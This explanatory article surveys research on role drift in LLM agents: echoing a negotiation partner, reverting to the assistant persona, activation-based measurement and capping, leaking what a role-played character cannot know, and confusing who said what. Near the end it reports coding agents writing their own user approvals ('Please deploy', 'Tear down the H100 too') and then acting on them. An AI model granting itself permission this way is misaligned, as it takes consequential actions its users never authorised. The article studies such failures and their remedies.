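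Letting the model reason before it replied lowered the rate only slightly, from 37.7% to 32.8%, and the rate was practically the same at low, medium and high reasoning effort. When Shekkizhar and colleagues read the reasoning, they found that models rarely checked whether a reply suited their role. In one example, a customer's agent planned to report the room details "back to the user", but only the hotel, whose messages arrive under the user tag, would read its message.

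Shekkizhar and colleagues report that 93.2% of all runs ended in a completed deal, and they looked for echoing only in those runs. Every conversation they checked had therefore succeeded, whether or not an agent echoed, so 93.2% is not the success rate of echoing conversations. The echoing rate in the other 6.8% of runs is unknown. If agents echoed in 30% of completed deals, the rate for all runs could be anywhere from 28% to 35%. A developer who tracked only completed bookings would not see the problem.

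Echoing began on average at turn 7.6. Most completed deals took fewer than ten turns, so this is also about when the parties start confirming terms, which gives the customer's agent something to copy. The experiment therefore can't fully separate the effect of conversation length from that of the stage of the deal. GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 echoed least, and when they did echo, they started earlier, around the third or fourth turn.

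In another test, the agents played a doctor and a patient, with no price to negotiate. Most models didn't echo at all, which Shekkizhar and colleagues think may be because a doctor's authority keeps the two roles apart. Gemini 2.5 models echoed in 15% to 18% of consultations, and Llama 3.1 8B in 30%, a much higher rate than in its sales conversations. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates are a poor guide to any current model, but they show that echoing can vary widely with the model and the task.

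### Falling back into the assistant's persona

Echoing is one form of role drift, the gradual departure from an assigned role as a conversation gets longer. Researchers had already noticed it in much older models. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024), Li, Liu and colleagues had two copies of Meta's LLaMA2-chat-70B talk to each other under different instructions, such as to answer in French or to sound joyful. Within eight rounds, the tested copy followed its own instruction less well and had begun to follow its partner's. The researchers suspected that the attention mechanism, which determines how much weight a model gives each earlier token, caused this. In a smaller Llama model, the share of attention going to the system prompt fell with each new turn.

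*Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) later tested seven models in far longer conversations, of over 100 rounds. The models played eight fictional characters, including the computer HAL 9000 and the vampire Lestat. In half of the conversations, the user interviewed the character about its life and tastes, and in the rest the user asked for ordinary help, such as a shortbread recipe or a plan for four days in Lyon. The researchers cut each conversation at several points and asked the same test questions after every cut, to compare a model's answers after no conversation, a short one and a long one.

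The models' answers became less faithful to the character's knowledge and style, and the models mentioned being language models more often. In the conversations themselves, the models drifted out of character faster when the user asked for practical help. All the conversations fitted within the models' context windows, so the models still had the role description when they stopped following it. Larger models drifted less, but even the largest drifted measurably.

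To find out what the models were drifting towards, Luz de Araujo and colleagues ran the same conversations without assigning a role. On a personality test, the role-playing models moved away from their characters' traits and closer to those of the model with no role. The number of word patterns that distinguished the role-playing models from the model with no role also fell by 41% over the full conversation. The models were apparently reverting to their default persona, not just becoming erratic.

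Whether a fading role is a problem depends on the role's purpose. When asked how to hurt someone as much as possible, Gemma 3 27B playing Lestat at first described well-placed blows, but after 102 rounds it refused. Models in a role also started out worse at following general instructions than models without one, and the gap narrowed as the role faded. But a tutor meant to teach by asking questions would be much less useful if it started explaining the answers instead. A test of accuracy could miss this failure because every answer might be correct.

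When a customer's agent talks to a hotel's agent, reverting to the default assistant role looks much the same as echoing the hotel, because assistants and booking clerks both make offers, confirm details and ask whether they can help with anything else. This may be why customers' agents did most of the echoing in the sales experiment. Shekkizhar and colleagues also suspect that the models' training as assistants plays a part, but their design doesn't show how much of the behavior is echoing and how much is reverting. A better test would pair the agent with a partner whose role is unlike an assistant's, such as a rude landlord.

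Newer models also drift from their roles. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) instructed GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B to play a student with ADHD who tells a friend about the school day. After every four turns, four LLM judges rated the student's symptoms on a scale from 0 to 54. When nothing reinforced the role, the average rating fell from 27.5 to 7.6 over 28 turns, even though the friend was still asking about lectures and homework.

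### Measuring drift inside the model

These studies all judge drift from what a model writes. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, measured it from internal activity in three open-weight models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Their method has four steps:

1. They instructed each model to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and collected 1,200 answers for each.
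2. They kept the answers that fitted the role and averaged the model's internal activity over them. This gave a list of numbers, or vector, for each role. They did the same for the model's default persona.
3. They subtracted the average vector of the fully played roles from the default vector. The result, v, is the Assistant Axis.
4. To score a new answer, they took its internal activity h and calculated how far it lies along v, written ⟨h, v⟩. A high score means that the model is close to its default persona.

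There is good evidence that the axis reflects something the models use. Lu and colleagues found that the role vectors differed most along a similar direction, with reviewers and consultants near one end and ghosts and bards near the other. They could also change a model's behavior by pushing its activity along the axis. Qwen, when told to be an economist and asked where it came from, normally said that Alibaba had developed it, but it claimed to have been born in São Paulo when they pushed it away from the assistant end. A professional role therefore often leaves the assistant's identity in place and adds some expertise.

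Lu and colleagues then had other models play users in four kinds of conversation, with no role assigned to the model under test. The tested model stayed close to its default persona in coding and writing conversations. It moved much further away when users discussed emotional problems or pressed it about the nature and self-awareness of AI. They also looked at individual messages and found that practical questions, requests for edits and well-defined tasks kept the model near the default. Confessions of distress, demands to describe its inner experience and requests to write in a particular voice moved it away.

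The content of a user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's next position on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it moved from its previous position. Much of what looks like slow drift may therefore be a response to the latest message. This fits the finding of Luz de Araujo and colleagues that practical requests gradually weaken a fictional role. Messages that keep a model in its assistant persona may also pull a model playing a vampire or a customer back towards that persona.

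The axis is less useful for checking whether an agent is playing the right role. Lu and colleagues found that models further from the default were more likely to answer harmful questions, but the correlation was moderate, between 0.39 and 0.52. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, but the model was far more willing to do harm as the demon. A developer can use the score to detect that Ms Novak's agent has begun to resemble an assistant, but a low score wouldn't show that it is acting as her representative.

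### An agent's earlier replies can carry a role with them

In the toy calculation of role inference, an agent's obliging replies gradually became evidence that it was a seller. *I Am Large, I Contain Multitudes* (Radmard, 2025) describes an experiment on how little evidence of this kind a model needs. The researchers first gave a model a persona that either offered dangerous advice on one subject or behaved well. After it answered questions in that persona, they asked it nonsense questions such as "Would teaspoons whistle symphonies when magnets learn origami?" and recorded how strongly it leaned towards yes or no. They then put the questions and one-word answers into a new conversation, without the persona's instructions.

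With Mistral Small 24B, answers from the badly behaved persona generally made the model favour worse advice in the new conversation than random answers to the same questions did. Since the questions were identical, only the pattern of yes and no could have made the difference. Llama 3.1 8B gave less consistent results. The effect reversed when the researchers collected the Mistral model's answers without the persona's instructions. Radmard suggests the model became defensive after seeing dangerous advice in its context that it couldn't explain.

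The researchers made the effect easier to find by choosing the questions that best separated the two personas. They also measured the probability of prepared answers instead of letting the model write its own. The result therefore shows that such transfer is possible but gives little evidence of how often it happens in ordinary use. Still, real transcripts include far more information about a role than a list of yes-or-no answers. If a developer switches an agent from selling rooms to buying them and keeps the transcript, pages of replies in a seller's voice will conflict with the new system prompt. Starting a fresh context with a neutral summary should carry over less of the old role.

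### Remedies and what they cost

Developers can try to prevent drift by changing the prompt, the harness or the model. The measured effects in the table are not directly comparable, because some are echoing rates, others show how much more slowly the simulated student's ratings fell, and the last is a reduction in harmful replies.

| Remedy | Measured effect | Added cost | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
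| Writing a more explicit role prompt | Small and uneven; Gemini 2.5 Flash still echoed 64–73% of the time | A few sentences | Shekkizhar and colleagues |
| Relabelling the history for each agent | Echoing fell from 9–82% to 0% | A small change to the harness | Luo and Laban |
| Adding a two-sentence reminder on a schedule | Drift slowed by 22% | Three short messages in 28 turns | Leins and colleagues |
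| Restating the whole role on a schedule | Drift slowed by 35% | Three copies of the role description in 28 turns | Leins and colleagues |
| Correcting the specific behavior that has drifted | Drift slowed by 87% | Repeated ratings by judge models, plus a monitor model | Leins and colleagues |
| Making the agent state its role in every message | Echoing at about 9% | A fixed reply format and a few extra tokens | Shekkizhar and colleagues |
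| Capping internal activity | About 60% fewer harmful replies to prompts that assign a harmful persona | Access to the model's internals | Lu and colleagues |

A fuller role prompt takes little effort, and every developer should write one, if only to remove ambiguous terms like "customer agent". It clearly isn't enough for a model that is prone to echoing. It also requires some foresight, because the identity boundary version lists the other side's concerns that the agent should ignore, and a developer may not know what sort of partner the agent will meet.

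The relabelling in the table is the function φ from the Linden example, which marks each message as the agent's own or its partner's. Luo and Laban compared it with giving both agents the same transcript with the same labels. They tested GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen-Plus in conversations of at most 20 messages between a person with a problem and a listener. Human annotators found echoing in 9% to 82% of conversations with the shared transcript, depending on the pair of models, and in none with the relabelled one.

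Relabelling corrects a real fault, but the drop to zero probably won't carry over to every system. Shekkizhar and colleagues already kept a separate history for each agent, and their agents still echoed. Luo and Laban themselves suggest possible causes besides confusing labels, including the influence of assistant training.

**Restating the role.** Leins and colleagues inserted either a short reminder or the full role description before the agent's next reply, then removed it. The other party never saw it. The effect seems to have been brief. On average, the student's rating rose by 0.8 points over the intervals in which the agent received the full description and fell by 5.2 over the other intervals, which include the steep drop at the start. Leins and colleagues also tried intervening only after the ratings showed drift, but overall this worked no better than a fixed schedule and didn't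 reduce the number of interventions.

Where a reminder is placed also matters. When Shekkizhar and colleagues added one to the end of the agent's own last message in its history, one customer's agent treated the reminder as part of its style. It confirmed the hotel's booking in the hotel's voice, then added a heading and the sentence "You are a customer agent." Putting the reminder in a separate, temporary message avoids this problem. Repeating the full system prompt before every user message also helped the older model that Li and colleagues tested, but took up a substantial part of the context window.

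**Correcting specific behavior.** The most effective remedy Leins and colleagues tested used the judges' ratings to decide what to correct. When the total rating had moved more than about four points from its first value, a monitor model received the role description, the last four messages and a list of 18 behaviors with their target and current ratings. It then wrote two to four sentences of advice for the agent's next reply. If the student had become too attentive, for example, the monitor could suggest a way to show distraction that fit the conversation.

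The 87% figure applies only to the later part of the conversation, after the first chance to intervene. Over the whole conversation, the average rating fell by about 8 points with this remedy and by about 20 without it. That is still a large improvement, but the monitor was correcting the same behaviors that the judges then scored. It also tried to keep the agent behaving as it had in its first few messages, so it would reinforce any mistakes the agent made in playing its role from the start. The method needs several additional model calls every few turns, and someone has to write the list of behaviors. For Ms Novak's agent, the list might include asking for terms instead of offering them and raising every requirement before accepting. Leins and colleagues tested the method only on the student's conversation, so its effect on bargaining is unknown.

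**Stating the role in every message.** Shekkizhar and colleagues required each reply to have two fields, a short description of the agent's role and then the message. The harness passed only the message to the other agent. The model therefore writes each message right after generating a reminder of its role.

The resulting 9% echoing rate is an average over 24 configurations, all with GPT or Claude Sonnet models. Shekkizhar and colleagues did not test the format on the Gemini 2.5 models, because those had trouble combining tools with structured replies. These included the model with the highest echoing rate, so the results don't show that the format reduces echoing from 70% to 9%. The test also left out the Llama models. An agent can also fill in the role field correctly and still write a message that doesn't fit the role. Leins and colleagues cite earlier work in which models still described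 their persona correctly when asked, while their behavior in open conversation drifted away from it.

**Capping.** Lu and colleagues intervened in the model itself. While it writes, their method replaces its internal activity h at certain layers by

h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0),

where v is the Assistant Axis, scaled to length one, and τ is a threshold. If the score ⟨h, v⟩ is above the threshold, nothing changes. If it is below, the formula adds just enough of v to bring it back up. Lu and colleagues report that this made Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B much harder to talk into a harmful persona, without lowering their overall performance on four tests of ability.

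A developer who uses a closed model through its maker's interface can't apply this method. The method is also designed to keep a model in its default persona, and Ms Novak's agent already tends too much toward that persona. To keep the agent in the customer's role, a developer would need an axis that separates a customer from an assistant, and would need to test whether holding the model at the customer end makes it a better customer.

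## Keeping a character to what it could know

An agent can match its role's voice and goals and still use information that the role could not have. Suppose the Linden Hotel tests its booking agent with a simulated guest. To save work, the developer gives the simulator the whole scenario, including the lowest price the hotel will accept, €125. The simulated guest haggles convincingly, but it opens at €125 and won't go higher. The test shows little about how the booking agent would do against a guest who doesn't know that price.

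A model can give a character knowledge it couldn't have when one record describes a scene for several characters. Games and simulations often keep a record of who is present, who can hear whom and which languages each character speaks. The harness passes this record to a model, which writes one character's lines at a time. The model reads the whole scene but has to speak as someone who saw or heard only part of it. People also find it hard to set aside what they know when they reason about someone who knows less, which psychologists call the curse of knowledge.

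Some developers let a single model write every part. In *Is this the real life?*, Zhou, Su and colleagues (2024) compared this method with separate agents that each had only their own information, using GPT-3.5 and Mixtral in 90 social situations. The single model's characters achieved their goals more fully, and people found its dialogues more natural. But its characters always reached a deal when they haggled over a price, whereas separate agents tended to walk away when agreement looked unlikely, so practice negotiations written by a single model will end in a deal too often.

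### Two scenes that differ in one fact

*The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) used 480 short scenes to test whether models can hold back what their character doesn't know. In one, two mechanics talk in Spanish about a mirror hidden in a warehouse, within earshot of a character who doesn't know the language. A companion then asks the character what the mechanics said. The model's input includes the Spanish sentence and a list of the character's languages. Although the model can translate the sentence, it should answer as a character who doesn't understand Spanish.

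A model might also name the warehouse by luck. Zhang therefore gave every scene a twin that hides a different object in a different place and is otherwise identical. For each reply, I(target) is 1 if the reply names the object or place from its own scene, and I(foil) is 1 if it names the object or place from the twin. Otherwise they are 0. Net use is the average of

D = I(target) − I(foil),

expressed in percentage points.

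In an invented example, a porter at the Linden says something in Spanish, and someone asks Ms Novak, who speaks no Spanish, what the porter said. In one version of the scene, the porter says that the key is in the kitchen, and in the other, that the umbrella is in the cellar. Four models play Ms Novak.

| Model | Reply in the key scene | Reply in the umbrella scene | Net use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaks twice | "A key, in the kitchen." | "Something about an umbrella." | (1 + 1) / 2 = 100 points |
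| Leaks once | "He's left a key somewhere." | "I didn't understand him." | (1 + 0) / 2 = 50 points |
| Guesses | "No idea. Try the cellar." | "No idea. Try the cellar." | (−1 + 1) / 2 = 0 points |
| Declines | "It was all in Spanish." | "It was all in Spanish." | (0 + 0) / 2 = 0 points |

Four of the eight replies name something from their own scene, so a simple count would give a leak rate of 50%. Net use averages 37.5 points because the guessing model's wrong answer in one scene cancels its correct guess in the other.

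A model could also score zero by never telling anyone anything. To catch this, Zhang ran control scenes in which the character could hear and understand the speech, and measured the share of replies that used it, called permitted use. A good role-player has low net use and high permitted use.

### Most open models repeat what the character missed

Zhang first tested 11 open-weight models with up to 40 billion parameters. Net use was 67 points when the character didn't speak the language, and 72 points when the scene record marked English speech as inaudible to the character. Every model scored above 45 points in both conditions. Gemma-4-31B summarised one inaudible remark as "Some drunken rambling about losing a glove in a sewer." When Zhang replaced the speech with noise, only 0.3% of replies named the hidden fact, so the models were taking it from the speech.

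When asked directly, the models usually identified the character's limits correctly. Zhang also tested this with a state probe, a separate question about the conversational state, in this case whether the character could hear and understand the speech. Ten of the 11 models answered correctly for at least 87% of the foreign-language scenes. In the scenes where the model answered correctly, net use was 68 points, about the same as overall. Misreading the scene explains more of the leak for inaudible speech, where two models, Phi-4 and Nemotron-3-Nano, were right only 34% and 54% of the time. Sometimes the character denies understanding the speech and then reveals part of it in the same reply: "I can't understand a word they're saying. Something about the parking lot, though."

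Net use was 82 points when the companion asked what the others had said. Even when the companion didn't ask for the content, net use was 53 points if the companion asked only whether the character had caught it, and 50 if the companion asked what to do next.

A second set of scenes added actions the character couldn't see and private messages it couldn't read. In scenes with newly invented characters, net use averaged 61 points over the four kinds of hidden information, ranging from 36 for foreign speech to 75 for unheard speech. Hidden facts also affected decisions. When Zhang had four of the models choose between two places to search, moving the hidden object to one place made the character 49 to 63 points more likely to choose that place. A simulated guest could therefore bargain as if it knew the lowest price the hotel would accept, without mentioning that price.

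Five of six proprietary models did far better. GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Grok 4.7, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed at or below 9 points in the main conditions and used permitted information in about 99% of control replies. The sixth, Claude Sonnet 5.5, scored 26 points when the record only listed the character's languages and, oddly, 36 when the record included an explicit statement that the character hadn't understood. With more reasoning, its score in the first condition fell to 3. Zhang did not repeat the second with more reasoning.

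Size alone doesn't explain the difference, since DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large open-weight model, scored 71 points for foreign speech and 78 for unheard speech. Reasoning didn't help most of the smaller open models either. Across seven of them, it left the leak of foreign speech unchanged and reduced the leak of unheard speech by 8.5 points on average. Almost all of that reduction came from Qwen3.8-27B, which fell from 73 to 18.

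Zhang, the study's only author, used short scenes that come from templates and hide one fact each. The exact rates probably apply only to scenes like these, and might be quite different in a long conversation with many characters. The automatic scorer recognises only 12 objects and 12 places. Human labels agreed with it on 773 of 782 replies, though an outside annotator supplied only about 150 of those labels. The effect in open models is large enough that a scoring error is unlikely to explain it.

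### The same limit in a different layout

Gemma-4-31B leaked unheard speech at 51 points in the first set of scenes and hardly at all in the second. To find out why, Zhang took the prompts from the second set and swapped in the system prompt, character description, scene record layout and companion's question from the first. In every version, the record marked the speech as inaudible.

Changing only the layout raised Gemma's net use from 0 to 62 points. The layout mattered much less for Qwen3.8-27B, but changing only the character's description raised its net use from 9 to 68 points. Both effects reappeared in 96 new scenes, where Gemma's net use rose from 0 to 96 points. Two other models, Falcon-H1-34B and Seed-OSS-36B, rose to 100 points when only the question changed.

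None of these changes affects what the character can hear, and Gemma could still read the scene, since it used audible speech in at least 83% of control replies. A model that had learned a general rule against repeating what its character missed would have passed with either layout, so Gemma's good behavior seems to have depended on what the prompt looked like. A pass therefore shows only that a model keeps to what its character could know with that prompt. The agent needs testing again if the developer later adds a field to the scene record or rewrites the character's description.

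Testing one format change at a time may not be enough. Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed at 0 points when Zhang changed only the layout or only the description, but it reached 21 when all four features changed together. Claude Sonnet 5.5 rose from 0.5 to 13 points with the same four changes. The other four proprietary models stayed at or below 1 point, so some models can keep a character to what it could know in every format Zhang tried.

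In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) tested theory of mind, the ability to work out what others know, believe and want. They found that reasoning models coped better than others when the wording of a test changed. This doesn't conflict with Zhang's results, because Zhang ran the format experiments with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting. It remains open whether more reasoning would have kept Gemma and Gemini from leaking.

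Zhang suggests that models leak because they continue a scene as its author would. Fiction writers often translate foreign speech for the reader and report what a character failed to notice. When Zhang asked the open models to write the character's line as the scene's author, leakage was 76 points for foreign speech and 81 for unheard speech, compared with 82 and 87 when they played the character. These similar results fit the explanation but don't establish it, since the study didn't examine the models' internal activity.

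### Stating what someone knows and acting on it

Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) had earlier found a similar gap with simpler questions. Their *SimpleToM* dataset has 1,147 two-sentence stories in which someone lacks an important fact. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model has to say whether Mary knows about the mould, whether she will pay or report it, and, once told that she paid, whether that was reasonable.

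GPT-5 correctly identified what the person knew 98.5% of the time, but it correctly predicted their behavior only 64.4% of the time and correctly judged whether that behavior was reasonable only 40% of the time. Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%. The 40% score suggests that the model often judged the person as if they knew what the reader knows. "Reasonable" is slightly ambiguous, but people answered the three questions more consistently than the models did.

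In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026) found an even wider gap when they ran the same stories on Llama-3.1-8B. It recognised what the person knew 99.4% of the time but predicted the person's behavior only 28.9% of the time, compared with the 88.1% and 38.5% that Gu and colleagues had reported for the same model. The two teams' results differed more on the judgment question, where Saxena and colleagues reported 26.2% and Gu and colleagues 54.6%. The measured gap therefore depends on how researchers ask the questions and score the replies, even when the stories are fixed and there are only two possible answers. It also depends on the test. On OpenToM, a different set of stories, the three models that Saxena and colleagues tested did at most 8.5 points worse at applying a mental state than at recognising one. All three were fairly small,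 with 7 to 20 billion parameters.

These studies support Zhang's main finding that a model can state correctly what someone knows and then fail to use it. But the tasks differ in ways that matter to a developer. In SimpleToM, the model is an onlooker that chooses between two answers and must infer from common sense that Mary can't see into the can. In Zhang's scenes, the record states what the character missed, and the model speaks freely as that character. An agent could predict Mary's purchase correctly and still let its own character repeat a remark the character never heard. GPT-6 Sol's near-perfect score in Zhang's scenes also doesn't show that newer models have closed the gap that Gu and colleagues found in GPT-5, because the two models took different tests.

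Ackerman (2026), in *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, had models play a text-based game in which they must act on what others know rather than describe it. People enter and leave a room while others move objects between containers. At the end, one person has to name the contents of a container, and a correct answer earns that person's team a point. Before that, the model can tell someone what it knows or ask for information, either of which loses half a point, or it can pass without losing anything. It should inform a teammate whose knowledge is out of date, but say nothing to one who is already right.

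Without reasoning, models older than GPT-5 did no better than chance. The newest models, also without reasoning, matched ten human volunteers at tracking what other players knew, but none reliably detected when its own information might be out of date. With reasoning, the best models were nearly perfect at both. Reasoning helped most when the right move was to say nothing, because models without it tended to share information with the other player whether or not it was useful.

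Ackerman's game is closer to negotiation than Zhang's scenes are. Ms Novak's agent is supposed to know her €140 limit and must decide whom to tell, so an agent that leaks a buyer's budget has failed to keep a secret. The simulated guest that opens at €125 is using information its character shouldn't have, which is a different fault with different remedies.

### Ways to stop the leak

Zhang compared several remedies. The rows in the table come from experiments that used different scenes and sets of models, so small differences between rows mean little.

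| Remedy | Effect on the leak | Effect on permitted use | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a rule that the character knows only what it could perceive and understand | Down by 20 points for foreign speech and 19 for unheard speech | Down by 9 points | The model following the rule |
| Listing first what the character perceives | Down by 65% on average | Down by 2 points | A list with no hidden facts in it |
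| Letting the model filter the scene | From 31 to 2 points for foreign speech, but only from 57 to 48 for unheard speech | Down by 29 points for foreign speech and 41 for private messages | The model removing neither too little nor too much |
| Removing inaccessible content before the model sees it | From 61 points to 0 | Up by 0.6 points | Correct records of who can access what |

A written rule is easy to add, but it left most of the leak in place, since the open models had started above 80 points. Gu and colleagues also found that a general instruction to consider everyone's mental state did not improve GPT-4o's predictions of behavior. A specific reminder helped much more. When they put the model's own answer about what the person knew into the prompt, its accuracy on behavior rose from 49.5% to 82.8%, although its accuracy on judgment reached only 42.2%. Saxena and colleagues saw a similar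 improvement in Llama-3.1-8B, from 28.9% to 63.2% on behavior.

The idea of working out what a character knows before answering goes back at least to *Think Twice* (Wilf, Lee and colleagues, 2023). In one of its examples, a woman fills a cup with whole milk, and a man swaps the milk for oat milk while she isn't looking. Asked which latte she believes the customer got, models often said oat instead of whole milk. Wilf and colleagues had the model first pick out the events the woman knew about, then answer from a new prompt containing only those events. On one set of questions about false beliefs, this raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 41% to 70.5%. Putting both steps in one prompt raised it only to about 51%, perhaps because the model could still read about the swap. When people picked out the events instead of the model, accuracy reached 96%.

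Zhang's results also depended on the quality of the lists. Gemma-4-31B wrote clean lists and then leaked almost nothing. GLM-4.7-Flash included the hidden object or place in 91% of its lists for foreign speech, and six models often listed inaudible speech as something the character had heard. So someone has to check the lists. A program can do this only if it knows what is hidden, and then it could usually have removed the information beforehand.

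Zhang's most reliable remedy has the harness, rather than the model, decide what the character could know. Using its records of the scene, the harness keeps the events the character can perceive and replaces each of the others with whatever part is still observable. If Alex hides an object and the character can't see what it is or where it goes, the model receives only "Alex appears to put something away." Deleting such events altogether also stopped the model from leaking what the character couldn't know, but in a test with four models, the characters then mentioned the visible part in only 32% of replies, compared with 100% when the model received that part.

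This works only if the records are right. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Staying In Character*, tested a similar method on characters from eight novels. They labelled each fact with the characters who could know it, whether because they were present, their organisation shared it or everyone in the story knew it. Their agent, which ran on GPT-5 mini, searched only the facts its character could know. It refused 81.2% of the questions its character couldn't answer. When it could search all the facts, it refused 49.8%.

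When Tang and colleagues shuffled the labels at random, the agent still refused 77.2% of the questions it should have refused, but its accuracy on questions the character could answer fell from 68.1% to 30.5%. A developer who checks only for leaks could therefore miss bad labels, because the main symptom is that the character can no longer answer many questions about its own life. The researchers' judgments about who could know each fact also determined which answers counted as correct, so the 81.2% is what careful labels can achieve. A harness that assigns labels less carefully would probably do worse.

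The developer can easily limit the Linden's simulated guest to what a guest would know by writing the simulator's context from the guest's side alone. That context includes the dates, the budget and the reason for the trip, and leaves out the hotel's instructions. Giving the two negotiating agents separate contexts likewise limits each to what its own side would know.

### Knowledge that no filter removes

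Filtering the context doesn't remove what a model learned in training. In *CHARM*, Han, Park and colleagues (2026) tested whether models set this knowledge aside when playing 40 real and fictional characters from five cultural regions. For example, a model playing Shakespeare should say that he doesn't know Beth Harmon, the chess prodigy in a modern television drama. If then asked who taught her to play, the model should decline to answer. The question comes with five possible answers, including the true one and a refusal, so a model could pick the true one by luck. They therefore also asked the model the question while it played Harmon, to check that it knew the answer.

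GPT-5.5 identified the limits of its character's knowledge 86.9% of the time but answered within them only 45.2% of the time. It did well with modern inventions such as smartphones, and nearly all its failures involved specific people and fictional characters. The format may exaggerate the problem, because the prompt told the model both to answer as the character would and to "select the correct answer", which could reasonably mean the true answer.

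In a follow-up test, Han and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the character knew the person, then asked the factual question in the same conversation. The model declined to answer 80.6% of the time, compared with 10.4% when asked only the factual question. They caution that it may simply have been staying consistent with the "No" it had just given. A developer who uses this remedy should also ask about things the character does know, to check that the agent doesn't refuse those too.

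## Tracking who is speaking and to whom

At the Linden, nearly every message Ms Novak's agent has received so far came from the hotel and was meant for the agent to answer. If Ms Novak joins the chat herself, her agent has to work out who sent each new message, who its addressee is (the person or agent it is for) and whose turn is next. Role tags aren't enough to answer these questions, because messages from Ms Novak and from the hotel may both arrive under the user tag.

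Suppose the hotel's agent offers the room at €135 with breakfast but no free cancellation, and adds, "Go ahead and book it." Ms Novak asks, "Can you hold it until six?" A mistake in any of these tasks would change what her agent does.

| Task | The facts | The agent's mistake | What it then does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | The hotel wrote "Go ahead and book it" | It takes the words for Ms Novak's | Books a room she can't cancel |
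| Addressee | Ms Novak is asking the hotel | It thinks she is asking her own agent | Promises to hold a room it doesn't control |
| Next turn | The hotel hasn't answered her yet | It replies before the hotel does | Accepts the offer before anyone knows if the room can wait |

The person being addressed isn't always the one who should speak next. If Ms Novak writes, "Book it once they agree to hold it," she is addressing her agent, but the hotel has to speak next. Mistakes about who said something could be the most harmful, because they change who appears to have given permission.

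### When Claude Code answered for its user

An agent can get attribution wrong even with only one person in the conversation. *The worst bug I've seen so far in Claude Code* (Dwyer, 2026) describes two cases from January 2026 involving Anthropic's coding agent. In one, Gareth Dwyer, a programmer, had asked the agent to preview an article and list the five worst typos. It found five, then wrote, "Those are all intentional actually, leave them as is. Please deploy." It then published the article with the typos. When Dwyer asked about this, it replied, "Ha, no that was your message!" Then it corrected the typos and published the article again.

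In the other case, Claude Code failed to finish a search for cheap flights. It asked whether to rerun the search for the missing routes, then answered as if it were Dwyer. In that answer, it thanked the agent, called the results good enough and promised that Dwyer would check the other routes by hand.

In April, *Claude mixes up who said what* (Dwyer, 2026) added reports from other users. In one, Claude wrote "Tear down the H100 too", an instruction to shut down a machine with an expensive AI chip, and claimed that the user had said it. In another, Claude asked whether to commit its changes to the project's history, and treated its own message as the user's approval.

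These case reports show that the error occurs and can lead to real actions. They don't show how often it occurs, because nobody counted the conversations without it. Dwyer saw it a few times in one day and then not again for months. Dwyer suspects that people notice it only when the agent gives itself permission to do something bad.

### Was the harness or the model at fault?

Dwyer believed that the harness, Claude Code, was labelling some of the model's internal messages as the user's, which would explain why the model was so sure that Dwyer had written them. But Dwyer later added that several readers doubted this, because people had seen similar errors with other models and interfaces, including ChatGPT's website. The errors also seemed to occur more often when a conversation had nearly filled the context window.

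The wording of the messages is another reason for doubt, because "Please deploy" reads like a user's request rather than mislabelled reasoning. Models can write the user's side of a conversation, so Claude may have written Dwyer's reply and carried on as though Dwyer had sent it. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that models may judge a passage's source more by its style than by its role tag, which could explain why Claude later attributed the message to Dwyer.

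Staff at Cursor, the maker of another coding tool, have confirmed faults of both kinds. In a support thread titled *Agent appears to inject fake user_query / Human transcript*, a user running Claude Opus 4.7 reported in May 2026 that the agent had offered several options and then acted on a reply, "I choose B" in Chinese, that the user never sent. Staff identified two bugs:

- The harness sometimes told the model that its previous reply had been cut off, even when the reply was complete. In another thread, *Cursor Agent automatically injects false "previous response was interrupted" continuation*, staff confirmed that this hidden message made the model start a new turn on its own.
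- The model sometimes copied the markers around a user's message into its own output, where the result looked like a real message from the user.

Staff later said that updates had made the false interruptions much less common, but that they were still tracking the imitation messages.

Anthropic doesn't appear to have explained Dwyer's cases publicly, but its release notes for Claude Code mention related faults in the harness. By April 2026, Anthropic had fixed a bug that misattributed some messages to the main agent when the user typed them while viewing one of its helpers. In June, it fixed another bug that treated messages from scheduled tasks and outside programs as keyboard input, which let them approve a pending action.

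A change in July is closer to what Dwyer saw. Anthropic added a statement to background-task notices that no human input had occurred, to stop the agent acting on "fabricated in-transcript approvals". Anthropic doesn't say in the note where these approvals came from, but the phrase fits a model writing its own permission better than a harness mislabelling a genuine message. Anthropic also reports that a later model, Mythos 5.1, is less likely than previous ones to "hallucinate inputs". Such inputs could include more than invented user messages, but the report suggests that the company attributes part of the problem to the model.

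Users can't easily tell from the agent's behavior which of the two causes is responsible. In March 2026, Anthropic changed Claude Code to clear old reasoning when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. The software developer Willison (2026) recounts that, because of a bug, Claude Code cleared the reasoning again on every later turn. This made Claude seem forgetful, although the model didn't cause the problem. Even Anthropic needed more than a week to find the cause.

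Both harnesses and models therefore make attribution errors, and Dwyer's cases look more like model errors. In a particular case, the raw session record could show whether the model generated the disputed message or the harness inserted it.

### Following a meeting of four people

*Evaluating Large Language Models Abilities for Addressee, Turn-change, and Next Speaker Prediction* (Fukuda, Kano and colleagues, 2026) tested the other two tasks on recorded meetings from the AMI corpus, in which four English speakers play members of a design team. The main test used ten sessions with 4,051 utterances. After each utterance, a model had to say whether the speaker was addressing one of the four participants, the group or nobody, and who would speak next, using only what had happened so far. The model was told who had spoken each line, so the test didn't cover attribution.

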